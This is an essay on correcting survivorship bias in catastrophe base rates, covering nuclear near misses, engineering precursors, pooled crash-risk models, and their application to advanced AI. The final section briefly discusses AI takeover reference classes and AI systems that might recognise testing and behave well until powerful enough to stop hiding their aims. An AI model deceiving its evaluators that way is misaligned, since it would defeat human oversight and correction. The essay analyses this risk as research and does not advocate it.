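Steinhardt's explanation is that anything with a global impact must either start out large or be able to grow, and copying and coordination are both ways of growing. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly, and developers could probably train them to coordinate in large groups. He therefore expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a 10% disaster over 25 years, though he presents this as a personal judgment.

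These traits are useful because people can check for them before knowing how a technology turns out. But Steinhardt drew the list from catastrophes, which is the opposite of the skeptics' mistake of drawing theirs from successes. Even if most catastrophes involve a self-replicator or a coordinated group, most microbes and most organizations never cause one. He partly answers this by explaining why predators and diseases rarely wipe out a species. To wipe one out, a predator usually has to reach prey that have not evolved defenses against it, and needs other food when that prey becomes scarce. But he doesn't count all the self-replicators and organized groups that did no great harm, which a base rate would require.

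### Close calls with nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are no smaller nuclear wars to extrapolate from, but there are plenty of near misses. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London think tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which they think somebody nearly used nuclear weapons. In November 1979, the American early-warning center mistook a training tape for a Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip set off another alarm there. In 1995, Russian forces mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile.

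The most famous near misses come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to arm the torpedo, but another officer talked him out of using it.

The number of close calls depends on the definition. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reports 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984 alone, or nearly three a week.

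The cases are also not all independent. Four of the 13 described by Lewis and colleagues happened in the autumn of 1962, during the Cuban crisis or just after it. The list is probably incomplete, too. Americans did not learn until 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, and did not learn until 2002 about the order to arm the torpedo. Little is publicly known about any incidents in China or North Korea.

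### What surviving ten close calls can show

Suppose there have been ten independent close calls, and each had the same chance q of becoming a war. The chance of at least one war is then

1 − (1 − q)^10

| Chance that each close call becomes a war | Chance of at least one war | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 40% | 60% |
| 10% | 65% | 35% |
| 30% | 97% | 3% |
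| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Even a small chance of escalation per close call adds up to a serious risk over the whole period. But all ten close calls ended without a war, which is strong evidence against the higher values. The anthropic shadow hardly affects this evidence, because most nuclear wars would have left survivors. Someone who initially thought that a 1%, 5% or 30% chance of escalation per close call was equally likely should now give those values probabilities of 59%, 39% and 2%. Their average estimate falls from 12% to about 3%.

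Survival is weak evidence on whether a close call has a 1% or a 5% chance of leading to war, because it favors 1% by only about 1.5 to 1. The difference matters a great deal for policy. If close calls happen once every eight years, a 1% chance means a risk of war of about 0.1% a year, and a 5% chance means about 0.6%.

Discovering more close calls may barely change the estimated risk of war. Suppose we know only that none of them led to war, and use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance that the next one will. With ten close calls in 80 years, that chance is 1 in 12, and the yearly risk of war is 10/80 × 1/12, or 1.0%. If historians discover another fifty from the same period, the estimated rate of close calls rises sixfold, but the chance that the next one escalates drops to 1 in 62. The yearly risk is then 60/80 × 1/62, or 1.2%. With a thousand close calls it is still 1.2%, the same as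 Laplace's rule gives for 80 years without a war and no information about close calls.

A count of close calls therefore adds almost nothing by itself. Close calls become useful when separate evidence, such as testimony about what the submarine's officers said to each other, shows how near each one came to war.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

The best-known method breaks the path to war into steps. Baum and colleagues describe a 2008 model by the cryptographer Martin Hellman of a war between the United States and Russia that begins with a crisis like the one over Cuba:

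yearly risk = rate of triggering events × chance of a major crisis × chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon × chance of full-scale war

Hellman used history for the first two numbers, which were 0.06 triggering events a year and a one-third chance that each leads to a major crisis. No crisis has reached the last two steps, so he guessed a probability between 10% and 50% for each. Multiplying the four numbers gives a range of 0.02% to 0.5% a year. The first two numbers also rest on little data, since he had only three triggering events.

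Hellman raised his estimate to about 1% a year in a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, meaning anything from a third of a percent to 3%. He argued that 10% was too high because the world would have been unlikely to have survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence at that rate (the chance would have been about 1 in 1,000). He argued that 0.1% was too low because one major crisis in 66 years implies about fifteen in a thousand years, and he thought at least one of those would probably end in nuclear war.

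That lower limit depends almost entirely on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and the people who managed it disagreed. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100. With one such crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a risk of 0.5% to 0.8% a year, and Bundy's imply 0.015%. If Bundy was right, fifteen such crises would have only a 14% chance of leading to war, and Hellman's argument against a risk of 0.1% a year fails. Neither man knew about the battlefield weapons or the nuclear torpedo. This is a good reason to think Bundy's figure was too low, but it isn't enough to work out the correct one.

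In CRASSH's *Less Hollywood more car crash*, Simon Beard, who studies human extinction at Cambridge, compared Hellman's first estimate with three others. One is from Lundgren's *What Are the Odds* (2013), which uses Bayesian methods because direct evidence is so scarce. The table adds Hellman's later figure and a survey by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, which asked experts how likely it is that a nuclear catastrophe will kill at least 10 million people by 2045. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, their median answer was 5%, which works out at about 0.2% a year.

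| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | War from a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, later chapter | Major nuclear war | About 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | US–Russian war started by a false alarm | 0.001% to 7% |
| Lundgren, 2013 | Nuclear war, over the previous 66 years | More than 1% |
| Dennis and Armstrong, 2015 survey | Nuclear war that could cause extinction | About 0.05% |
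| Williams and colleagues, 2024 survey | At least 10 million deaths | About 0.2% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. A war that could end humanity should be rarer than a war of any size. But even for a single kind of war, the top of the range given by Barrett and colleagues is 7,000 times the bottom. Beard concluded that the risk of nuclear war was probably around 0.1% a year and could be considerably higher. That seems a reasonable summary of these papers, though it is still based on guesses rather than data.

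Baum and colleagues declined to give a number because it would require "considerable guesswork". The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) likewise described ways a war could start without trying to estimate the risk.

### Luck or working safeguards

Experts who read the same files disagree about what the close calls mean. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky and that individuals often prevented disaster by ignoring protocol. In *"On the brink"—really?*, Tertrais (2017) reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful and that none of the incidents came very close to war.

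Even the facts can be uncertain. Some historical accounts deny that the Soviet submarine was ever close to firing its torpedo.

Knowing what stopped each incident, and what would have happened otherwise, is more informative than deciding whether to call it a near miss. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, an American false alarm has to pass through three increasingly senior conferences before it can lead to a launch. A false alarm that officers dismiss at the first conference is evidence that the checks work, but one that reaches the president is evidence that the earlier checks failed, even if the president then decides correctly.

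In an invented example, if 1,000 alarms reach the first conference, 50 reach the second and 2 reach the third, we can estimate that the first stops 95% of them and the second stops 96% of the rest. Only the last step still requires a guess. Without the breakdown, we would know only that none of the 1,000 alarms led to war.

Tertrais has a good reply to the claim that individuals' caution is luck. If officers in several countries repeatedly choose caution over decades, that looks more like a reliable human tendency than luck. Still, ten cautious decisions out of ten are compatible with a 26% chance that the next one will be reckless. Lewis and colleagues are also right that a procedure deserves little credit when somebody had to break it to prevent a war.

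### Accident precursors in engineering

Engineers analyze near misses in much the same way. They call a partial failure that could have led to an accident a precursor, and they use precursors to estimate the risk of accidents that have not happened yet. Hellman explains the method with the Concorde crash, which took four steps:

1. A tire burst after hitting debris.
2. Pieces of it ruptured a fuel tank.
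3. The leaking fuel caught fire.
4. The fire brought down the plane.

Concorde's tires had often failed before the crash, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could therefore have estimated the probabilities of the first two steps from Concorde's own record. For the other two, Hellman suggests starting with fires on other aircraft and adjusting for differences in design.

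Suppose, for illustration, that a tire failed on one flight in 2,000, one failure in ten pierced a fuel tank, one leak in twenty caught fire, and half of the fires destroyed the plane. Then one flight in 800,000 would crash. If one leak in four caught fire instead, one flight in 160,000 would crash. This estimate is still uncertain, but it no longer depends on a record of zero crashes.

Hellman believes that such an analysis might have grounded Concorde in time, though hindsight makes this look easier than it was. Hellman also quotes a magazine article listing cracks in the wings, parts of rudders that had fallen off in flight, and 152 engine problems, 55 of which counted as "significant risks". None of these problems is among the four steps of the crash. To know how well precursors predict accidents, we would also need to know how many aircraft had similar problems and never crashed.

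The method works best where parts fail often enough to count. Hellman notes that a cooling pump in a nuclear power plant usually either works or doesn't, whereas political crises vary by degree and it is hard to say which of two was more dangerous. Engineers can also test pumps repeatedly, which is impossible with an event like the Cuban missile crisis.

Precursors also help only if a disaster has early stages that people can see. Burst tires will usually precede an accident like Concorde's. If a particle collider could set off vacuum decay, there would be no partial decay to warn the physicists. A lack of near misses is therefore reassuring only if the technology would fail in stages and somebody is looking for near misses. AI incidents, too, can serve as precursors only to catastrophes that would begin with similar incidents.

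## Estimating a corrected base rate from a full list of technologies

A technology's near misses are mostly evidence about that technology. To estimate the risk of a new technology, forecasters have to use the records of other technologies, including failed ones, and they need a rule for how much weight to give those records. Economists have worked out such a rule for stock markets.

### Learning about American crashes from other countries

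In a 2020 working paper, van Binsbergen and colleagues attributed about a third of the American equity premium to survivorship. To reach that figure, they asked how an investor should judge the risk of a crash in the United States. They collected yearly returns for 55 stock markets between 1920 and March 2020 and counted a crash whenever a country's shares lost more than 30% in a year, in dollars and after inflation.

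Almost half of the markets had stopped trading at some point. Where a government had nationalized companies or kept investors from using their wealth, the economists recorded a 100% loss and returned the market to the sample once investors had regained basic rights. Jorion and Goetzmann had assumed a 75% loss for failed markets, but this count would be the same because either loss is a crash.

An investor who looked only at American history would find five crashes in 100 years and put the yearly risk at 5%. The investor in the model also learns from the other 54 markets. She assumes that each country has its own crash risk, p, drawn from a shared distribution. The model uses a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average risk across countries is α/(α + β). The larger α + β is, the closer the countries' risks lie to that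 average.

For a country with k crashes in n years, Bayes' rule multiplies two terms:

- the shared distribution, which is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)
- the likelihood of the country's own record, which is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The product is another Beta distribution, and its average is the estimate for that country:

estimated risk = (crashes + α) ÷ (years + α + β)

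Using the other countries' records therefore has the same effect as adding α imaginary crashes and β imaginary quiet years. Laplace's rule has the same form, with one imaginary case of each kind. Laplace chose those numbers without any data, but the investor estimates α and β from the crash records of all 55 markets.

If w stands for α + β, the formula can also be written as a weighted average:

estimated risk = own rate × n/(n + w) + average rate × w/(n + w)

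*A Bayesian workflow for securitizing casualty insurance risk* (2024) explains that this kind of pooling is mathematically identical to a common form of "credibility weighting", an older actuarial method that insurers use. The paper uses pooling to set starting estimates for new insurance programs with only a few years of claims.

In the working paper, the average crash risk is 9.25% a year, and the other countries' records carry about as much weight as 55 years of a country's own data. So α is about 5.1, and the estimate for the United States is about (5 + 5.1)/(100 + 55), or 6.5%. The full model gives 6.4% because it averages over many possible values of α and β.

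| Market | Years | Crashes | Own rate | Estimate after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.2% |
| Morocco | 41 | 0 | 0% | 5.1% |
| Netherlands | 94 | 4 | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| China | 47 | 2 | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| United States | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Turkey | 34 | 12 | 35.3% | 19.7% |

The Netherlands and China have the same crash rate, but the Dutch record is twice as long, so the Dutch estimate stays closer to that rate. Switzerland and Morocco have never had a crash by this definition. The model moves Morocco's estimate further toward the average because its 41 years without a crash could more easily be luck than Switzerland's 100. Pooling also lowers some estimates, including Turkey's, which falls by almost half.

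The 95% interval for the American risk is 3.0% to 10.8%, so the 1.4-point correction is small compared with the remaining uncertainty.

According to the published version, American returns were higher than investors could have expected partly because some possible crashes didn't happen, and partly because share prices rose as investors learned that crashes were rare. The working paper attributes about half of the excess of 2 points a year to each cause. Only the absence of crashes has a clear counterpart in the history of technology, since the second cause depends on market prices. The change in estimated crash risk is therefore a better guide for technologies than the figure of one third.

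### A procedure for technologies

Pooling doesn't correct for survivorship by itself. If the pool contains only survivors, it pulls every estimate toward the survivors' average. Anyone applying the method to technologies would need to build the list with care:

1. **Define the harm and its severity.** The harm might be an accident or a side effect that kills at least 1,000 people. It is worth repeating the count at several levels of severity. In the table above, China looks slightly safer than the United States, although one of its two crashes cost investors everything.

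2. **Choose the unit of exposure.** Years suit a nuclear arsenal and flights suit an airliner. Exposure ends when people stop using the technology, just as follow-up in a medical trial can end when a patient drops out, as *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025) describes. Every record should also cover complete periods. The working paper's data stop on March 23, 2020, near the bottom of the pandemic sell-off, so 2020 counts as an American crash even though shares finished the year higher. With complete years, the United States had four crashes in a century instead of five.

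3. **List every technology that met a stated test of danger when it appeared.** The list has to include the ones that people later abandoned or restricted. The test can use only facts available at the time, as Anarkulova and colleagues did when they decided which countries counted as developed. It shouldn't depend on whether anyone had given a warning, because CFCs sold for decades before the first clear one. Whether a product would reach millions of people is a better test. A nuclear car that never reached the roads goes on the list with zero exposure, so it doesn't affect the accident rate.

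4. **Estimate how many failures are still missing.** Two historians could search separately, one in newspapers and the other in court records. Suppose they find 20 and 15 failures, and 10 of these turn up in both searches. The newspapers contained 10 of the 15 failures in the court records, or two-thirds. If they also contained two-thirds of all failures, the total is about 30. The historians have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, because famous failures tend to turn up in both searches. The selection-odds formula can then adjust for the gap.

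5. **Fit the shared distribution to the full records.** A simple average of the technologies' own failure rates would overstate the risk, because people abandon some technologies after bad luck. If every technology had a 10% risk of failure per period and people dropped each one after its first failure, the average recorded rate would be about 26%. The Beta model avoids this by treating a single bad period as very little evidence.

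6. **Report a range.** It should cover the disputed entries on the list, the missing failures, and different assumptions about how alike technologies are.

Most of the work would be compiling the list of technologies. Historians of technology would have to assemble it from archives, whereas economists could buy much of theirs. The published study drew partly on Finaeon, a commercial provider of historical prices, according to Lippincott Library's *Research Spotlight*.

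The fates of some technologies will also stay unknown. Chambers and colleagues note that when a company disappears from a stock exchange, scholars sometimes cannot find out whether it went bankrupt or another company bought it at a fair price. Historians could calculate the base rate twice, first counting all technologies with unknown fates as failures and then counting them as successes, and report both results.

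Periods with missing data are harder to handle because they are unlikely to be typical. Van Binsbergen and colleagues had no data for Argentina or Brazil before the middle of the century. They argue that records are more likely to be missing for bad times than for good ones, which would make their correction for the United States too small.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a list of 30 technologies still in use gives an average risk of serious accident of 2% per period. The pool carries the weight of 10 observations, so α is 0.2 and β is 9.8. Historians then find ten abandoned technologies, with an average risk of 34%. The average for all 40 is

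(30 × 2% + 10 × 34%) ÷ 40 = 10%

If the pool still carries the weight of 10 observations, α is now 1 and β is 9.

| The technology's own record | Estimate from survivors only | Estimate from the full list |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 periods, no failures | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 40 periods, no failures | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 40 periods, 1 failure | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 400 periods, 10 failures | 2.5% | 2.7% |

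For the technology with one failure in 40 periods, the estimate moves from (1 + 0.2)/50 to (1 + 1)/50. For a new technology, it moves all the way from the old average to the new one, because there is nothing else to go on. In general, restoring the failures adds

8 percentage points × 10/(n + 10)

to the estimate for a technology with n periods of its own. That is 8 points for a new technology and 0.2 points for one with 400 periods.

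The correction can still matter when a technology has a long record. If a technology has never failed, its estimate is α/(n + 10), so restoring the failures multiplies the estimate by five however long the record is. After 40 periods without a failure, that adds only 1.6 percentage points, but five times the risk could matter a great deal if a failure would kill thousands of people.

The example also unrealistically keeps the weight of the pool fixed. Adding ten dangerous technologies to 30 fairly safe ones makes the group more varied, so each member is weaker evidence about the others. If the weight fell from 10 to 4, the technology with one failure in 40 periods would have an estimated risk of 3.2% instead of 4%. The estimate for a new technology would still be 10%.

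That 10% is an average over technologies whose risks may differ widely. In the fitted distribution, half of all technologies have a risk below 7.4%, and one in twenty has a risk above 28%. A forecaster with no other information about a new technology cannot tell where in this distribution its risk falls.

### How wide the range should be

The average and the weight of the pool are both uncertain. In the working paper, the 95% interval for the weight runs from about 25 to 114 years, even with 55 markets. Estimates from a list of 40 technologies would probably be less certain.

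Suppose the average in the example could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, and the weight anywhere from 5 to 20 observations. The estimate for the technology with one failure in 40 periods then ranges from 2.8% to 6.7%, and the estimate for a new technology from 5% to 15%. A forecaster who reported only 4% and 10% would overstate the precision of the estimates.

The range is much harder to narrow when no technology on the list has ever caused the harm being estimated, as is true of existential catastrophe even with the abandoned technologies restored. The data then give an upper bound on α/(α + β) but don't show how far below that bound it lies.

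*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) addresses the same problem in robotics. It deals with events so rare that nobody has observed them, where the estimated rate is "highly sensitive" to the starting distribution. Engineers supply only a few facts about the event's likely rate, and the method calculates bounds on the estimate across all the starting distributions that fit those facts.

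Suppose a forecaster will say only that there is at least a 90% chance that each technology's risk of causing a catastrophe is no more than 1 in 1,000. After a hundred technologies without a catastrophe, the estimated risk could be anything from zero to about 1 in 720, depending on how the forecaster spreads the probability within those limits. Reporting a single number would hide an assumption about that spread, which the forecaster has no grounds for making.

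### Who decides what goes on the list

The American correction is much smaller with a different list of countries. In *From bias to balance*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Harahliad (2025) fitted the same model to 16 advanced economies. For 1921–2020, the correction raised the estimated American crash risk only from 4.00% to 4.38%. For 1870–2020, it raised the estimate only from 4.03% to 4.09%, because the average risk across the 16 countries was just 4.16%.

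The difference comes partly from the data. Harahliad used a database that reconstructs returns without gaps and measured them in each country's own prices, while van Binsbergen and colleagues used dollars and treated some closures as total losses. As a result, Harahliad counted four crashes in Japan over 133 years, while van Binsbergen and colleagues counted six over 98 years.

The choice of countries also affects the correction. Harahliad's list leaves out Turkey, the Philippines, Poland and Argentina, which had the highest crash rates in the larger sample. Leaving out Argentina is hard to defend if the aim is to judge what an investor could have known in 1920. Argentina was then one of the world's ten richest countries, and it is missing from a list of advanced economies because of what happened later. But the larger sample includes the Philippines, which few investors in 1920 would have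 thought closely comparable to the United States. A list based only on what people knew in 1920 would probably give a correction between those from the two samples.

The same dispute would arise over technologies. In the invented example, a skeptic could lower the average risk from 10% to 4% by adding 60 harmless inventions, such as the zip fastener. A critic could raise it by adding every product that led to a lawsuit.

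Researchers could limit this kind of manipulation by writing down the test of danger before looking at any outcomes. Two people with opposing views could then apply the test separately, using descriptions of each technology that stop at the date it appeared. They would still disagree about some entries, but they could publish the estimate with and without those entries to show how much the disagreement affects it.

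### Whether technologies are similar enough to pool

The model assumes that, before looking at the crash records, the investor has no reason to think one country riskier than another, which is a strong assumption even for countries. Van Binsbergen and colleagues report Stambaugh's objection that an earlier model of this type, which gave all mutual funds a common starting distribution and assumed no prior information about it, corrected too strongly for survivorship. They reply that stock markets were more alike in the 1920s than they are today, and that crashes are too rare to estimate from one country alone.

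That reply is reasonable for the countries that had stock markets in the 1920s, but several of the riskiest markets joined the sample much later, including Turkey, whose record begins in 1987.

Pooling can also make a dangerous case look ordinary. If Turkey's economy really crashes every three years, the model's estimate of one crash every five years is too low. Similarly, a technology much more dangerous than any before it would get an estimate close to the average until it had built up a bad record.

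*Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (2025) describes a more selective way to pool data on drug side effects. Estimates for rare side effects are often too imprecise when each group of patients is treated separately. The method scores how similar the groups are on five traits and shares more information between similar groups. The US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to state an expected rate of side effects before a trial begins. Since nobody has enrolled at that point, the paper suggests using the trial's eligibility criteria to find comparable patients.

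A new technology is in much the same position, since we can see its traits before it has a safety record. Suppose 30 of the 40 technologies in the invented example are easy to test on a small scale and have an average risk of 5%, while the other ten are not and have an average risk of 25%. The overall average is still 10%, but a forecaster who knows whether a new technology is easy to test on a small scale should not use it.

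Dividing the list by traits soon leaves too few cases in each group. Sorting 40 technologies by three yes-or-no traits creates eight groups with an average of five members each. People can also influence the result through their choice of traits, so they should choose the traits before they see the failure rates.

### Failures that happen together

Stock markets often crash in the same year. A second version of the working paper's model therefore raises every country's crash risk together in bad years, such as 1931, 1974 and 2008, when more than a fifth of the markets crashed. In this version, the American crash risk is about 2% in an ordinary year and 41% in a bad one. About 10% of years are bad, so the long-run average is 5.9%, close to the 6.4% from the version that treats crashes as independent.

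The average barely changes, but if most crashes happen in bad years, two decades with few crashes mainly show that there were few bad years.

A war, a long period of weak regulation, or a faulty part that many manufacturers use could also cause several technologies to fail at once. A model that ignores this will give too narrow a range. Forecasters could reduce the problem by separately estimating how often the shared cause occurs, as the economists did with bad years, though there may be only a handful of historical examples.

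### Risk that changes over time

A third version of the model allows the shared danger to change once, at an unknown date. In this version, the danger rose sharply at some point between 2001 and 2008, most likely in 2008. A bad year added about 24 percentage points to each country's crash risk before the change and about 80 after it. With bad years 16% of the time, the American crash risk is about 6% a year at the old level and 15% at the new one.

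The model could not detect any change until the data reached 2008, so an investor using it in 2007 would have badly misjudged the following years. Van Binsbergen and colleagues leave open whether the increase is permanent because they have little data from after the change.

Wachter and Zhu (2024), in *Learning with Rare Disasters*, show that people can also err in the other direction, rationally believing for years that the risk of disaster is high when it is low. Extending the record further back may not help because, as Chambers and colleagues point out, a longer record is more likely to include changes of this kind.

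Technologies usually change more than stock markets do, because engineers learn from failures and improve their designs. The estimate should therefore give more weight to recent periods for a mature technology and to early periods for a new one, as with the first jet airliners.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the listed technologies had 40 failures in 200 early periods and 24 failures in 1,400 later ones. The failure rate is 4% overall, but 20% in the early periods and 1.7% in the later ones. A forecast for the first years of a new technology should start from 20%.

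## Applying a corrected base rate to advanced AI

Forecasters who correct the base rate by counting abandoned technologies still have to decide whether it applies to advanced AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI should be treated like earlier technologies, but they also deny that anyone can calculate its risk by counting past cases.

### AI as a normal technology

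In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control of them. They expect AI to follow the same patterns unless there is specific evidence that it won't. One such pattern is slow adoption. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

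Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand their trials only gradually. Careful companies also did better. Waymo, which has a strong safety record, leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its license. Narayanan and Kapoor think the safety records helped cause these results, which supports Yann LeCun's claim that buyers don't want dangerous machines. But they also give the counterexample of social media companies, which had little reason to fix their products because the harms were so hard to prove.

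In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the pair respond to the writer Derek Thompson, who argues that AI is unlike earlier technologies because even its developers don't know what dangerous abilities will emerge. They cite the history of computer security. Early internet worms gave attackers a huge advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defenders recovered with better software, rewards for reporting flaws, and automated tools that found flaws at a scale no person could match. The pair concede that this period was painful, and that attackers can use a new capability without waiting for the slow process of adoption. The second point matters because slow adoption was a main reason to expect enough time to adjust.

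The 2025 essay also predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of these predictions have already failed or soon will.

None of this gives the skeptics a low base rate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that past cases are an excellent guide to coin tosses, a good one to car accidents, and a poor one to political upheavals. They consider past cases an even worse guide to extinction from AI. In their view, we cannot use animal extinctions or deadly accidents to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

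Someone can consistently say that AI resembles electricity in how fast it spreads but not in the worst harm it could do. However, they can't then use electricity's good safety record to reassure people about the worst harm from AI.

The pair call an AI catastrophe of this kind a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, before better measurements settled the question. A speculative risk can still have a probability. Someone who is 90% sure the danger isn't real, but would put the risk at 20% if it were, should put the overall risk at 2%.

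### Humans as the comparison

The main alternative is to compare AI with a new species more capable than existing ones. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* estimates what different reference classes imply about the chance that superhuman AI wipes out humanity within 50 years.

| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Other threats that people say could end humanity | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |
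| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Newly dominant species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

The averages depend on weights that Freitas-Groff chose by judgment. The estimates for inventions all use the Jeffreys prior, so they differ only because the list of inventions varies in length. The lowest estimate corresponds to a list of about 80 inventions and the highest to a list of about seven.

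The highest figure for species comes from large animals. About 67% of their genera (groups of closely related species) died out after humans spread around the world. But humans are one of four living genera of great apes, and the others caused no known extinctions. Averaging over all four lowers the estimate to 17%, and averaging over all 72 genera of primates lowers it to 0.9%.

Counting other apes corrects a survivorship bias on the pessimists' side. People think of humans because humans took over, just as skeptics think of radio because it stayed in use. The correction is right only if other apes are fair comparisons for superhuman AI. Someone who thinks humans dominate because of an ability chimpanzees lack can reasonably leave chimpanzees out.

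Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison with species. They argue that modern humans owe their power to tools and knowledge, because human biology has changed little since prehistoric times. If that is right, intelligence alone wouldn't make an AI system powerful, though it might still become powerful by using the same tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they expect people to keep such systems from gaining power. Steinhardt's work on past catastrophes gives some reason to doubt this, because AI can copy itself, as diseases did, and might coordinate in large groups, as armies did.

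*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) uses species to make a different argument, that general intelligence can endanger the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves in several ways. Klotz adds that animals that survived mass extinctions tended to be small, with flexible diets, and that larger-brained mammals now face a greater risk of extinction. On this view, even an AI that shared human goals could create dangers it failed to foresee.

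Klotz acknowledges that this comparison has a survivorship problem, because most lineages without general intelligence died out and we notice the few that lasted, but replies that at least some of them lasted, while no generally intelligent lineage has yet done so. This reply compares the most durable of a vast number of lineages with a single species that is still alive, which is like judging an ordinary stock market by the American one. It also compares a whole group of related genera with one species.

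Typical mammals are a fairer comparison. Even at the highest extinction rate Snyder-Beattie et al. give for them, 58% of species would survive 300,000 years, so humanity's survival so far is unremarkable. The record includes only one generally intelligent species, which hasn't gone extinct, so it can't show whether intelligence makes a species safer or less safe.

### Whether AI allows a second try

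Whether turbojets or new species are the better comparison for AI depends largely on whether people can learn from AI's failures. Early planes, boilers and cars were dangerous. They became safer because each failure was small enough for society to survive and clear enough to trace, and people then fixed the design or abandoned it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to treat AI the same way. They imagine a robot that ignores traffic laws or steals when told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. They argue that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job. They call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". If this pattern holds for AI, the technologies that survived testing are the right comparison.

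The argument is weaker if an AI system can tell when people are testing it. Unlike a turbojet, such a system might behave well until it has enough power to stop hiding its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

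The size of the failures matters even more. Suppose a technology has 20 serious failures before engineers make it safe. If each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too big to recover from, the chance that at least one will be is about 2%. If the chance for each is 1 in 20, the total rises to about 64%. The history of aviation might help estimate the number of failures, but it can't help estimate the chance that one is too big to recover from, because no plane crash could have ended the human race. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry that a company whose AI agent controlled almost every consumer device could do enormous damage with a single error. They want governments to prevent any company from gaining that much control.

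In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways that humanity could survive AI:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Governments ban the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it.

Trial and error could help bring about a ban, since an accident might persuade governments to act. But countries and companies would still have strong reasons to keep developing AI, and a ban would need the whole world's agreement. Trial and error could also make it easier to detect dangerous AI reliably. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that this would be enough, because more powerful AI leaves less room for mistakes.

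Humanity needs only one of the four safeguards to work. For the risk to be 5%, each safeguard would need a 53% chance of working even if the others had failed. For the risk to be 0.5%, each would need a 73% chance. Moderately more confidence in each safeguard is therefore enough to turn a worrying estimate into a fairly comfortable one.

### What forecasters predict

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics. The rest were experts on various risks. Hadshar reports these median forecasts for 2100:

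| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the chance of a disaster on the scale of the first row, from any cause, at about 9%. Estimates from the historical record are close to that. Steinhardt's rate of 0.2% a year gives 14% by 2100, and a direct count of such disasters gives about 7%. The extinction forecasts can't be checked this way because human extinction has never happened.

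Participants disagreed about whether people could make AI safe by trial and error. Some thought people might get only a few chances, especially if AI improved quickly. Others expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because of the danger, while others thought its efficiency would tempt people to use it there anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that these written reasons were mostly speculation, with few quantitative models, and note that few people changed their minds. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a longer discussion that the institute later organized among 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI.

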